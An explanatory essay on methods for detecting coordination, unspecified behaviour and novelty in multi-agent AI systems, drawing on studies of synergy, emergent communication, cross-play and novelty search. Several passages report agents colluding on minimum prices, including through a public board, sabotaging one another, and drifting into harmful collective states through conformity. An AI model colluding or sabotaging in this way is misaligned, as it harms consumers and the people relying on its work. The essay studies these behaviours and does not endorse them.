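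The study used two kinds of shuffle. A row shuffle randomly reassigns each round's guesses among the agents, which preserves the round's total but removes any lasting roles. A column shuffle rearranges the record in time. Riedl's main text describes it as preserving each agent's own behaviour while disrupting the alignment between agents, but the appendix describes moving two-round blocks of the whole group's guesses together, which would also break up each agent's habits. If it does, the flaw in I_min means that agents that ignore one another but behave consistently could still beat the null model.

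On the practical criterion, only about 3.5% of groups had a p-value below 0.05, when chance alone would give 5%. Combining the p-values of all the groups gave an extremely significant result, and so did a separate test of whether scores typically exceeded those from shuffled data. Riedl concludes that the groups as a whole show emergence, but the criterion could not reliably identify it in any particular group. On emergence capacity, by contrast, about 32% of groups passed individually. The rates were 37% with the plain prompt, 44% with personas and 18% with the theory-of-mind prompt.

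Surprisingly, the theory-of-mind groups, which were told to think about one another, did worst. One possible explanation is that the feedback is a shared cause, like the traffic light. All ten agents learn at once that the total was too high, and they all lower their guesses. To test this, Riedl simulated agents that carry out binary search and ignore everyone else, then removed from the real data whatever these agents would have done. In a version of the emergence-capacity test with three categories of guess instead of two, only the theory-of-mind groups then scored above the null model (p = 0.025). When Riedl removed only straight-line trends over time, the plain and persona groups passed and the theory-of-mind groups did not. The simulated agents are the better comparison, because they respond to feedback as the prompt instructs. So the evidence that the plain groups coordinated is weak,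 though on the practical criterion the scores of all groups taken together stayed above zero after the simulated agents' behavior was removed.

The evidence from groups of three also favours the theory-of-mind prompt. I₃ was clearly positive with this prompt and close to zero with the other two. G₃ was close to zero, so the third agent added little to the best pair. Riedl interprets this as each agent aligning itself with the group's total rather than forming distinct links with particular agents, which it could not see. If so, the dependence between agents is real but indirect.

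Agents also differed in lasting ways. A statistical model that gave each agent its own typical guess or rate of change often fitted better than one that treated agents alike. This happened more often with personas and most often with the theory-of-mind prompt. The shuffles give less clear evidence of roles. More groups had a significant G₃ against the column shuffle than against the row shuffle, which Riedl takes as a sign that persistent identities matter. It could equally suggest the opposite, because a score that stays high after the guesses are randomly reassigned can't depend much on which agent made each guess.

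However, success did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted which groups would succeed, but their combination did, with synergy helping more when redundancy was also high (an interaction of 0.24, p = 0.014). Riedl suggests that redundancy reflects a shared aim and synergy reflects complementary contributions, and that a group needs both. The analysis used only the first ten rounds, because groups that fail play longer and have more time to develop synergy. About 23% of groups had already finished by then, so Riedl gave extra weight to similar groups that had not. The estimated effect of the theory-of-mind prompt on success through increased synergy fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

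Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per prompt for each. Llama 3.1 8B solved the game in at most 14% of groups under any prompt, and most of its groups kept alternating between too high and too low. The other three models succeeded in 51% to 75% of groups and showed stronger signs of synergy. One of them, Qwen3, often kept reconsidering its guess when the group's feedback conflicted with its own search, until Riedl added an instruction to repeat its last guess when this happened.

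Riedl acknowledges that the study used a single task and that measures limited mostly to pairs miss larger combinations. The records were also short, so Riedl used few categories and several corrections to limit upward bias in the estimates. Riedl also checked the results with MMI, arguing that it overestimates redundancy and so gives conservative estimates of synergy. But in the equations, each extra bit of redundancy adds a bit of synergy if the left-hand sides stay the same, so overestimating redundancy would also overestimate synergy. The check was stricter in practice, with about 20% of groups passing, but it also used a different correction for small samples.

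### Changing something and watching the response

Analysts who can rerun a system can test for coordination more directly. They can change what one agent does, or what a second agent can observe of it, and see whether the second agent's behaviour changes.

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish positive signalling, in which an agent's messages are related to what it observes or does, from positive listening, in which messages change the behaviour of the agent that receives them. Most of the measures they found in earlier work detected only signalling, so those measures could not show whether the messages affected the receiver.

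In the experiments, two agents learned to play simple games in which a table of payoffs determined each agent's reward. The payoffs changed at random every round, and both agents could see them. Each agent could send a message before acting. When each agent had two possible actions, an agent's messages had a mutual information of about 0.20 with its own next action, compared with 0.001 for random messages, so the agent appeared to be announcing its plans.

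Lowe and colleagues then trained agents while replacing every message with a random one before it reached the other agent. The agents still appeared to announce their plans, with a mutual information of about 0.20 between their messages and actions, although the messages could not have helped. This happened because the same neural network produced both the action and the message, so information about the action leaked into the message. When the researchers used separate networks, the mutual information fell to 0.03.

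The researchers measured listening by changing the message an agent received, keeping everything else the same, and calculating how much its choice of action changed. They call this measure the causal influence of communication. Changing the message had practically no effect in 89% of the games with two actions and 99.9% of those with eight. The agents could predict each other's actions about as well from the payoffs alone as with the messages.

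Checking whether one agent's messages correlate with the other's actions is a poor substitute, because it can miss listening. Suppose A always announces its action truthfully, and B always chooses the best reply. If the payoffs are random, the best reply to the same message varies from game to game. Averaged over many games, the messages have no mutual information with B's actions, although B is listening closely. The message and the payoffs determine B's action only in combination, as in the exclusive-or example. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) describes positive listening as a relatively weak requirement and adds a version that accounts for how sensitively an agent listens.

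Cutting a channel is a cruder intervention, and its results are easy to misread. At the doorway, the engineers could cover A's camera and see whether the threes continue. If they stop, A may have been watching B, or it may be failing because it has never had to navigate with a black image. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks can break down when their input changes, even if the missing part contained nothing useful. A better test would be to show A a recording of B from another day, which looks normal but is unrelated to what B is doing now. Lowe and colleagues also recommend training agents from scratch with and without the channel and comparing the results. Even that can miss communication, because agents without a channel may earn the same reward another way, such as by following a fixed convention.

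If the behaviour continues after a communication channel is removed, the agents may have another channel. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell goods with identical wholesale costs and told each to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. To test whether the coordination depended on the board, an experimenter would have to hide it too, or show false prices on it. Economists sometimes go further and force one seller to change its price.

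Another option is to replace a partner. The engineers could swap B for a scripted robot that crosses in twos and see whether A changes its timing. If A's battery were the cause, its timing would stay the same. With language-model agents, the replacement should behave plausibly, since an agent that recognises the experiment may act differently.

Cross-play extends this idea to agents trained separately. Suppose the engineers train ten pairs of robots from different random starting points and then mix the pairs. If one pair learned to cross in threes and another in fives, a robot from each may block the doorway when they meet. If the mixed pairs score much lower than the original pairs, success depended on a private convention. If they score no lower, the robots may have learned to adapt to anyone, or all ten pairs may have learned the same convention.

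The card game Hanabi made this problem well known in reinforcement learning research. Players cooperate, but each sees everyone's cards except their own, and they can give only a limited number of hints. Around 2020, researchers found that agents trained by self-play could score close to the maximum with their usual partners but very badly with separately trained ones, because they had developed private conventions for using hints.

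### Agents that match because they share a model

Cross-play is harder to interpret with language models because two agents that run on the same model have the same training and tend to make the same choices, even if they have never exchanged a message. The shared model is a common cause of everything they do.

Anthropic gives an example from an early version of an experiment in which agents built a computer game together. Thirty agents on the same model started at the same time, and each could create and name a branch, a separate line of work in the project's files. Eighteen of them chose the name "mvp-game-loop".

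There are so many possible names that 18 of 30 agents can't have chosen the same one by chance. But to decide whether the agents influenced one another, we need to know how many would choose that name if each worked alone. If a lone agent chooses it 60% of the time, we should expect 18 of the 30 to choose it without any influence. The match was a pattern without coordination, and a poor outcome for a team, since agents dividing up work need different names. Anthropic treats it as a failure caused by conformity, which seems the best interpretation.

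A null model for such cases can use an artificial group made up of one agent from each of 30 separate runs. If matches are as common in this group as in the real groups, the model and the prompt can account for them. Another of Anthropic's examples comes close to this test. In several separate runs, agents asked to write short fiction, with no guidance on the subject, titled their first submission "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents in different runs could not have influenced each other, so the repetition must come from what they had in common.

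Other examples are less clear. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could communicate, so some may have copied others. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, or betraying the others, but all do better if nobody does, the agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time. They could also communicate, so we can't tell from their choices alone whether they made an agreement or reasoned identically.

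The majority-following study, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (published in *Science Advances*, according to ScienceAlert), deals with this problem much better. De Marzo and colleagues found that most models preferred one option's name to the other, especially if the names meant something. The models strongly favoured "yes" over "no", for example. A thousand agents with that preference could all agree without responding to one another. The researchers therefore used the letters k and z, and randomly swapped which letter stood for which option during the experiment, so that a preference for k would favour each option equally often. They also started every group with an even split.

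They then measured how an agent's choice depended on the choices it saw. If m is the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second, the probability that an agent chooses the first option is approximately

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β is the majority force. If β is 0, the agent ignores the others and chooses at random. Suppose 60% of the others support the first option, so m is 0.2. If β is 1, the agent chooses that option about 60% of the time. The researchers used a β of 3.75 to match how quickly groups of GPT-4 Turbo agreed, and at that value the agent chooses it about 82% of the time. The formula fitted every model they compared except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which went slightly against small majorities.

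This also explains why there is a limit to how large a group can be and still reach full agreement quickly. For a group of N agents to do so, β must be above roughly half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β falls as the group grows, so it eventually drops below the required value. The limit was about 80 agents for GPT-4o.

Swapping the letters rules out a shared preference as the explanation, so the study shows coordination, though of a very simple kind. Once all the agents agree, their choices are identical and have no synergy, so 1,000 agents in complete agreement would not count as emergence by Riedl and Rosas's criterion.

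Shared preferences and mutual influence can also operate together. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied populations of agents that settle on one word from a pair. Flint's university, City St George's in London, reports that with the pair "straight" and "gay", Llama agents individually preferred "straight", but groups of six or more settled on "gay". If the agents had only been expressing a shared preference, larger groups would have settled on "straight" more reliably, so the reversal must have come from their interaction.

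Whether a group returns to its earlier behavior when the original conditions are restored can be another clue. De Marzo told ScienceAlert about more recent work in which groups of individually well-behaved agents settled into harmful collective states through conformity, and restoring the original conditions did not simply undo the shift. Agents without memory that acted only on a shared preference would return to their earlier choices as soon as the conditions were restored. Agents that influence each other can stay in the new state because each still sees what the others are choosing.

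## What counts as unspecified

Two robots that respond to each other may only be following instructions. Once the engineers know that robot A's crossings depend on robot B's, they still have to find out whether that pattern was already in something they provided. They have to check each kind of thing they provided, because a pattern missing from one may be present in another.

| Layer | What it contains | How it could lead to crossing in threes |
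|---|---|---|
| Explicit rules | Code that tells an agent what to do in a given situation | An engineer wrote that a robot gives way after three crossings |
| Reward | The number that a learning agent tries to collect | The engineers paid a bonus for every third crossing in a row |
| Prompt or role | Text that sets an agent its task or character | A prompt told language-model controllers to deliver in batches of three |
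| Tools and channels | What agents can use, see and send | A booking system for the doorway offered slots only in threes |
| Training data | What a model learned from before anyone gave it the task | A model learned from records of traffic wardens who let cars through in threes |

An engineer who checked only the prompt would find the threes in one of these five cases and miss them in the other four.

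Training data is a difficult layer to classify. People who set up an experiment with language-model agents usually did not choose the text the model learned from, so that text isn't part of their specification. But a habit the model learned from it did not arise from the agents' interaction either. Listing the layers checked ("not in the rules, reward, prompts or tools; training data unknown") is therefore more informative than just calling a pattern unspecified.

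An instruction can also have little effect. Anthropic had swarms of agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. One prompt told them only to form teams and work together, another said which types of team to form, and a third made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The prompts made little difference, but the choice of model made a large one. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files and abandoned many conflicting changes, while those running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly kept to their own files. That division of files probably came more from the models' training than from the prompts.

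Sometimes a missing communication channel explains the pattern. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that tried to get their jobs through 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests. An engineer could have predicted something like this just from knowing which channels the agents had, because an agent that cannot negotiate for a slot gains by asking more often than the others.

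A log of behaviour does not show which layer a pattern came from. In *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, Vega and Nowzari (2025) give the example of six objects moving steadily round a circle. They could be parts of one rigid object, like the ducks on a merry-go-round, or separate objects pushed along by the same outside force. They could also be robots that turn one way when they see another robot and the other way when they don't, or robots with a controller designed to make circles. The positions over time can be identical in all four cases. Vega and Nowzari put the last two in the same class of emergence because each robot's movement depends on the others'. To tell those two apart, an analyst needs the design as well as the log.

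### The surprise test

When a bank's accounting program does something unexpected, the programmer looks for a bug. When a group of simulated creatures does something unexpected, researchers may call it emergent and look no further. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, drew this comparison in 1999 and proposed three conditions for using the word:

- **Design.** A designer has built the system by describing local interactions between its components in one language, L1.
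- **Observation.** An observer who fully knows the design describes the behaviour of the whole running system, over a period of time, in another language, L2.
- **Surprise.** The two languages are distinct, and the link between the design and the behaviour is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

"Language" here means a set of terms. In the doorway example, L1 would contain sensor readings, motor commands, rewards and penalties, and L2 would contain turns and runs of three. The designer and the observer can be the same person. The observer has to know the design, so a visitor who is surprised when the robots give way, but doesn't know about the give-way rule, doesn't count as an observer.

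Ronald and colleagues tried the test on four examples. Simulated wasps passed. They placed bricks by looking up the arrangement of bricks around them, and they built structures strikingly like real nests. Langton's ant also passed. It moves over a grid of black and white cells. When it lands on a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left, and when it lands on a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right. After thousands of moves, it starts to build a "highway", a repeating strip that extends indefinitely in one direction.

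The third example was a robot with one behaviour for avoiding obstacles and another for seeking walls, which together made it follow walls. Luc Steels had called the wall-following emergent because describing it requires a new category, a constant distance from the wall, that neither behaviour uses. Ronald and colleagues disagreed because anyone who knows the two behaviours can easily work out the result, so needing a new category to describe a behaviour is not enough to pass their test.

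The test's main weakness, as the last example shows, is that its result can depend on who is watching and when. Simulated birds form a flock if they avoid crowding, match their neighbours' heading and move towards their neighbours' average position. The flock parts around an obstacle and then reunites. Ronald and colleagues thought this clearly counted as emergence when it was new, in 1987, but suggested that the same behaviour might no longer pass, because wide use in computer graphics had made it familiar. Two engineers can therefore disagree about the same log, and a researcher who hopes to report emergence has an incentive to judge behaviour surprising.

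Ronald and colleagues accept that the result of their test depends on how sophisticated the observer is. They modelled it on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, which also relies on a person's judgement instead of a formal definition. They also argue that the initial surprise matters less than how hard it is for an informed observer to resolve it by connecting the design with the behaviour.

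Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, use the term "unsurprising surprise" for surprise that persists even when people expect it. They imagine an engineer who uses an evolutionary algorithm to develop a litter-collecting robot. The robot picks up 72% of the litter, as the engineer hoped it might, but the engineer still can't fully explain how its sensors and motors produce that result.

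These replies make the test more stable, and one could even measure how long informed people take to explain a behaviour. But whether a behaviour is hard to explain is a different question from whether anyone intended it. Ronald and Sipper point out that engineers usually state the goal of an evolutionary algorithm in L2, the language of observed behaviour. In the litter example, the engineer asked for clean floors and left only the robot's method unspecified. The flock is similar, since its programmer chose the three rules to produce flocks. Under the definition used here, flocking was foreseen and therefore specified, even though its details impressed people in 1987.

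### Patterns that only simulation reveals

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines emergence without reference to observers. The definition applies to a system made of small parts whose states change according to fixed rules. A property of the whole system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from those rules and the external conditions, including the starting state, but only by simulating the system step by step.

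Bedau illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three were. A square block of four living cells never changes, which is easy to show because each cell has three living neighbours and no dead cell nearby has more than two. A five-cell shape called the R pentomino grows irregularly and throws off smaller shapes that travel away across the grid. As far as anyone knew when Bedau wrote, the only way to learn whether it would grow for ever was to run it, which shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

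Bedau's weak emergence does not depend on what anyone knows or expects. Even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to go through the steps. Weak emergence therefore cannot fade as people become familiar with a system, which is a clear advantage over the surprise test.

This is also why weak emergence does not match what we mean by unspecified. Engineers could simulate the doorway a thousand times, see the threes every time, and install the robots for that reason. The threes would be weakly emergent if only simulation could predict them, but they would also be what the engineers wanted. Conversely, a short calculation from the reward and the changeover time might have shown that threes were best. If nobody did that calculation, the threes would be unspecified but not weakly emergent.

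Weak emergence is also hard to establish in practice, because it requires showing that no shortcut for predicting the pattern exists, and failing to find one is weak evidence. Researchers can rarely predict a trained neural network's behaviour without running it, so almost anything it does would seem to qualify, including meaningless jitter. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain argues for adding the condition that the system's large-scale states be compressible, meaning that they can be described more briefly than by listing them in full. A log that repeats AAABBB for hours meets this condition, unlike a log of coin tosses. The condition would exclude the jitter, but not a pattern that the engineers had planned.

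### Subtracting the parts from the whole

Another approach replaces judgements about surprise with two lists. One contains the states the system could reach if each agent acted alone, and the other contains the states it reaches when they act together. Anything on the second list but not the first must come from interaction. Kubik proposed a formal version in 2003, and Szabo and Teo (2015), in *Formalization of Weak Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, extended it to agents that move, agents of different types, and systems that agents can enter and leave. The central formula is:

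emergent states = L(whole) − L(sum)

The minus sign means removing from the first set everything also in the second. L stands for language, because the method treats each agent as a grammar that writes symbols on a shared tape representing the environment. To get L(whole), the analyst runs all the agents together and records every distinct state until one repeats. To get L(sum), the analyst runs each agent alone and lays the results over one another in every possible order. Where two results conflict, an agent's symbol replaces the symbol for an empty part of the environment.

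We can describe each robot in the doorway example as away on an errand, crossing, waiting, or jammed against the other robot. A robot alone never waits or jams. The lists below are for a run in which the robots collided once.

| Joint state | In L(sum)? | In L(whole)? | Left after subtraction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both away | Yes | Yes | No |
| One crossing, one away | Yes | Yes | No |
| Both crossing freely at once | Yes | No | No |
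| One crossing, one waiting | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both jammed | No | Yes | Yes |

The subtraction correctly finds the waiting, but it also flags the collision, the failure that the waiting prevents. It would flag the waiting even if an engineer had written the give-way rule. Szabo and Teo say that the sum would ideally contain exactly the states the designers specified, but that it does so only if the agents are independent. If the designers specified that agents respond to one another, the subtraction still counts those responses as emergent, because it detects interaction rather than departures from what the designers intended.

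The table would also be the same if the robots strictly alternated, because the states don't record the order of crossings. The engineers could include recent crossings in each state, but they would first have to suspect that order mattered. Someone still has to choose what a state contains, even though nobody has to describe the pattern in advance.

Szabo and Teo demonstrated it on simulated ducks and geese flying over a grid of 64 cells. In one run, ten birds passed through 12 distinct states before the system repeated itself. The subtraction left 11 of those states, and ten of them met a definition of flocking the researchers supplied. Building the separate list takes the most computation. It contained 767 states for four birds and about 13.3 million for ten, although the ten birds together visited only 26 on average. Many of the listed combinations could never occur in practice.

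### Measuring the interaction directly

To avoid building that list, Szabo and Teo estimate the degree of interaction in each state. They measure how far the agents have moved from their starting state, subtract the change that each would have made alone, and call the state emergent if the remainder exceeds a threshold. This let them study 1,024 birds in about nine hours. But with a threshold of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, 4,060 of the 4,072 states counted as emergent, so the measure hardly narrowed the search. A higher threshold would leave fewer states but might discard interesting ones.

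The result also depends heavily on how one measures interaction. Szabo, Teo and Chengleput (2014), in *Understanding Complex Systems*, compared a measure based on each bird's distance from its nearest neighbour with a count of the birds following a rule about their neighbours. In a run with 4,096 birds and 4,868 states, the distance measure put 442 states in the top fifth of the scale and the count put 2,583 there. Both measures are rescaled so that the most interactive moment of a run scores 1, even if little is happening. Szabo and colleagues note that both can miss indirect interaction, and they left for later work the questions of how many flagged states are emergent and how many emergent states go unflagged. At the doorway, the distance measure would be highest whenever the robots were close together, whether they were taking turns or had just collided.

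A different test compares a team that communicates with one that doesn't. Zhao and Santos (2019), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, calculated near-optimal policies for both kinds of team on three standard problems. In one, two agents face two doors, with treasure behind one and a tiger behind the other, and each agent has an 85% chance of hearing the tiger behind the correct door. The expected reward over five steps was 7.0 when each agent acted only on its own information and 26.8 when the agents shared what they heard.

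Zhao and Santos looked for cases where the two teams observed the same things but acted differently. For each case, they plotted one team's possible total rewards against the other's, matched by rank, and fitted a straight line. If the line fits well (an R² above 0.95) but its slope is not 1, they call the difference Type I emergence. If the line fits less well, they call the difference Type II, a more drastic change. They also proved that communication can't lower the best expected reward overall. It can lower the expected reward in particular situations, because the team may give up reward in an unlikely situation to gain more in likelier ones.

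Oddly, under this definition, if communication raised every possible reward by exactly 10, the line would fit perfectly with a slope of 1 and neither type of emergence would be present. More importantly, the comparison isolates the effect of one layer, the channel, which the designers installed themselves and presumably expected to matter. It would also miss the doorway habit. Those robots learned to cross in threes without exchanging messages, so the team that doesn't communicate would already have the habit.

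### Three hard cases

In OpenAI's hide-and-seek study, seekers learned to ride boxes over the hiders' walls. This box surfing is the easiest of the three to call unspecified, because the researchers did not explicitly reward it and it surprised them. It does less well on the other tests. A quirk of the simulated physics explains it, so an informed observer's surprise should fade quickly. Someone could have worked out from the physics that surfing was possible, though probably not that the agents would learn it. One agent can also surf alone, which makes surfing in itself an individual skill rather than coordination, and subtraction would remove it if the list of separate behaviour included everything a lone agent is able to do.

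The Valentine's Day party in *Generative Agents*, a 2023 study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, is almost the reverse. Twenty-five language-model agents lived in a small simulated town. The researchers wrote into one agent's starting description that she wanted to hold a party at a café on 14 February. Over two simulated days, she and other agents spread the invitation, and five of the 12 agents she had invited turned up. One guest asked another to come with her, but her own starting description already said she had a crush on him.

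Subtraction would flag nearly all of this, because a lone agent can't attend someone else's party. But the prompt supplied the party, its date and place, and at least one of the motives. The researchers had also given the agents memory, planning and conversation, and they included the party partly to see whether news of it would spread. They left open who would tell whom and who would come. It is therefore fair to say that the agents coordinated their attendance at a party the researchers had specified. If the researchers had removed the line about the party from the prompt and the agents had still held parties, the case for an unspecified party would be much stronger.

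It is harder to classify the tournament that agents held in Anthropic's software experiment to decide whose rewritten version of a program should stand. The three agents had four hours and did not know about one another at first. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, and several runs included a contest. The agents were not prompted to hold a contest, but they could do so because they shared a machine where each could build and run its version.

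The agents' recorded reasoning gives some evidence about the other layers. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, called the contest a "bake-off", software engineers' usual term for a head-to-head trial, which suggests that the contest's form came from training data. The agent also noted that Rust would probably win and that it should avoid appearing to choose a measure for that reason. Its motive therefore came at least partly from its prompt, which told it to get the program into Rust. The losers' behaviour departs furthest from the specification, since they gave up the task their prompts had set. But developers also train these models to be cooperative, so even that behaviour may come partly from training.

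Subtraction is little help here, because the agents also sabotaged one another in many runs, and a lone agent would have had nobody to sabotage or compete with. The surprise test is not much better, since someone who knows how software teams settle arguments may find the contest obvious in hindsight. We would need to know whether Anthropic's researchers would have predicted the contest beforehand.

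### Writing down expectations before the run

Designers can settle that last point by listing the patterns they expect before they start. Ronald and colleagues briefly note that researchers who define emergence as a departure from an observer's model would want to document their expectations first, and that the first condition of the test could then become "Design (Expectations)". In the subtraction method, a list of what the designers expect the agents to do together would replace the list of what the agents do separately. The remainder is then what the designers did not expect, which is much closer to the meaning of unspecified.

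The list should be dated and kept with a complete copy of the specification, including prompts and tools. It should give probabilities, because "we thought this might happen" can mean almost anything. The doorway engineers might write:

| Expected pattern | Probability |
|---|---|
| Some kind of regular turn-taking | 90% |
| Strict alternation | 60% |
| Runs of a fixed length greater than one | 10% |
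| Runs of exactly three | 2% |

If the robots then cross in threes, the engineers can say that they expected turn-taking but not fixed runs. Unless there is something special about three, the 10% is a better guide than the 2% to how unexpected the habit was, because fixed runs must have some length and each particular length was unlikely beforehand.

The list of predictions can be too vague or too short. A prediction such as "the agents will coordinate somehow" covers every result, so nothing could count as unspecified. A very short list makes almost everything count, including things the designers would have thought too obvious to write down. It helps to have several people make lists separately, especially if some have no stake in finding emergence. Patterns from trial runs also belong on the list, since the designers have already seen them.

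With language-model agents, the designers could also describe the situation to a single copy of the model many times and ask what a group of agents might do. For the tournament, they would describe three agents with conflicting instructions and ask how the conflict might end. If the model often suggested a performance contest, the designers could have predicted the idea from the model alone. The contest could still settle the conflict effectively, but it would be hard to argue that the group had invented it.

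Once a system has run, its designers can no longer list their predictions, because they know what happened. The nearest substitute is to give the full specification to people who haven't seen the results and ask them for predictions. This shows whether an informed person could have foreseen the pattern, though not what the designers foresaw. It works best for obscure experiments, since most people who could make sensible predictions about hide-and-seek agents have already heard about the box surfing.

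## Measuring novelty: new compared with what

A behaviour that nobody specified is not necessarily new. An analyst measures its novelty by comparing it with a collection of known behaviours, called the reference set, so the result depends on what that set contains.

Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, distinguishes two meanings of "new". An idea is psychologically new if it is new to the person who had it, even if others had it earlier, and historically new if nobody had it before. A claim of historical novelty is always provisional, because a single earlier example would refute it. The definition of historical novelty in the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010) includes the words "so far as we know".

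For groups of agents, some useful reference sets fall between one individual's past and the whole of history. The table applies four of them to the doorway robots' habit of crossing in threes and to the contest Anthropic's agents held to decide whose version of a program to keep.

| Reference set | Crossing in threes | The contest |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier behaviour in the same run | New when it first appears | New when it first appears |
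| Other runs of the same system | New if no other pair of robots learned it | New only in the first run that had one |
| Strategies the designers know | New if the engineers had never come across it | Not new, because software engineers hold such trials |
| The human record | Not new, because cars cross one-lane bridges in batches | Not new |

Novelty within a run is the easiest to establish and the least impressive, because every behavior is new when the run starts. Comparing many runs shows whether one group did something unusual compared with similar groups. A list of strategies the designers already know depends on what they happen to remember. It also differs from a list of their predictions, since engineers can know a strategy well and still not expect their robots to find it.

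Nobody can search the whole human record, so people search part of it. Boden mentions an AI program whose design for a three-dimensional silicon chip received a patent. A patent office grants a patent only if it judges that the invention would not be obvious to a person skilled in the field. This test is stricter than finding no exact match, but it still depends on what the examiners found and considered obvious.

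For language-model agents, novelty within a run is very weak evidence of invention, because the idea may come from the model's training text.

### Distance to the nearest known behaviours

The usual formula for a novelty score comes from evolutionary computing. An evolutionary algorithm generates many candidate programs, keeps the ones that score best, makes altered copies of them, and repeats. This score normally measures progress towards a goal, which can lead the search into a dead end. For example, if robots in a maze score highly for finishing close to the exit, the search may settle on robots that drive into a cul-de-sac beside it. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) ignored the goal and rewarded robots for behaving differently from earlier ones. This method, called novelty search, needed significantly fewer trials to find robots that reached the exit than rewarding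 closeness to the exit did.

An analyst can use the same score without running a search:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the behaviour descriptor of the new behaviour, and μ₁ to μₖ are the descriptors of its k nearest neighbours in the reference set, starting with the nearest. The analyst chooses k and averages the distances from x to these neighbours. Lehman and Stanley's reference set combined the current generation of robots with an archive of earlier behaviours that had scored above a threshold when they first appeared.

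Suppose the doorway engineers describe each habit by the average number of crossings a robot makes in a row. Their reference set has five habits, with values of 1, 1, 1, 2 and 8. They then score two more pairs of robots, one with a value of 3 and one with a value of 8.

| Habit | Novelty with k = 1 | Novelty with k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Threes | 1 | (1 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1.67 |
| Eights | 0 | (0 + 6 + 7) / 3 = 4.33 |

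With k at 3, crossing in eights scores more than twice as high as crossing in threes, even though the set already contains eights but not threes. The formula measures how sparse the surrounding region is. That suits a search, since a rare behaviour is a good place to explore from. But an analyst who wants to know whether something has happened before should also report the distance to the single nearest neighbour.

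A novelty score also depends on the size of the set. If the descriptor and its scale stay fixed, adding behaviours to the set can lower the score but never raise it, so a score against 50 known behaviours is not comparable with a score against 5,000. Removing behaviours has the opposite effect. *BR-NS* (Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux, 2021) discusses searches that limit the archive to save computing time. If the limit is too low, old behaviours become novel again and the search can return to them repeatedly.

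They also propose a check that would work for other novelty measures. The analyst keeps the behaviours from an early stage and scores them again at later stages. Their average novelty should fall. If it does not, the measure is no longer accounting for what it has already covered.

### How the descriptor decides the result

Suppose the building now has ten robots, which cross the doorway in convoys of one or more. The engineers describe each pattern by two numbers. Alternation is the share of convoys that come from the opposite side to the convoy before, and group size is the number of robots in a convoy. The only known pattern is (0.5, 1), in which robots cross singly and the side changes half the time. There are two candidates:

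- P is (0.5, 3), in which robots cross in convoys of three and the side still changes half the time.
- Q is (1.0, 1), in which robots cross singly and the side changes every time.

With only one known pattern, the novelty score is the distance to it. On the raw numbers, P is 2 away and Q is 0.5 away, so P is four times as novel. But group size ranges from 1 to 10 and alternation only from 0 to 1, so the engineers might reasonably divide group size by ten to make the two comparable.

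| Candidate | Distance on raw numbers | Distance with group size divided by ten |
|---|---|---|
| P | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Q | 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

Q is now more novel than P, although the robots' behavior hasn't changed. The two would be equally novel if the engineers divided by four. If the building had only three robots and the engineers divided by three, P would again be more novel, at 0.67. If they had left group size out of the descriptor, P would have no novelty at all. Which pattern counts as newer depends on the descriptor, including the scale of each number in it.

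A common remedy is to scale the features using the data. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014), in *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics*, subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation, which measures how spread out its values are. This removes an arbitrary choice of units, but it makes the score depend on which other behaviours are in the collection. Suppose that in a larger collection of doorway patterns, the standard deviation is 0.25 for alternation and 0.5 for group size. P is then 4 units from the original pattern and Q is 2. If the collection later gains some long convoys, and the standard deviation of group size rises to 2.5, P is only 0.8 units away and Q is again more novel than P.

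Gomes and colleagues also used a fixed procedure to derive the features. The experimenter lists the groups of things in the task, such as robots and a charging station, and what can change about each. A program then calculates each group's size, average state, spread and distance from the other groups. It records each feature's average over the run and its final value. In three simulated tasks, searches using these features did about as well as those using features that experts had designed for the task.

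This reduces the influence of the experimenter's hunches, but the procedure still leaves out some information. In one task, robots had to share one charging station, as the doorway robots share a doorway. An average over the whole run shows how often the station was in use but not the order in which robots used it, so two quite different rotas could look almost the same.

The method can also weight each feature by 0.25 plus the estimated mutual information between that feature and success at the task. This helps a search focus on differences related to success. It is less suitable for judging novelty separately from effectiveness, because a pattern that is new only in features that have never affected success will get a low score.

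Including every available feature can make novelty harder to measure. Salehi and colleagues point out that when descriptors contain many numbers, the nearest and furthest neighbours are often almost the same distance away. It is best to fix the descriptor and its scale before seeing the results, then report whether the ranking holds under other reasonable choices.

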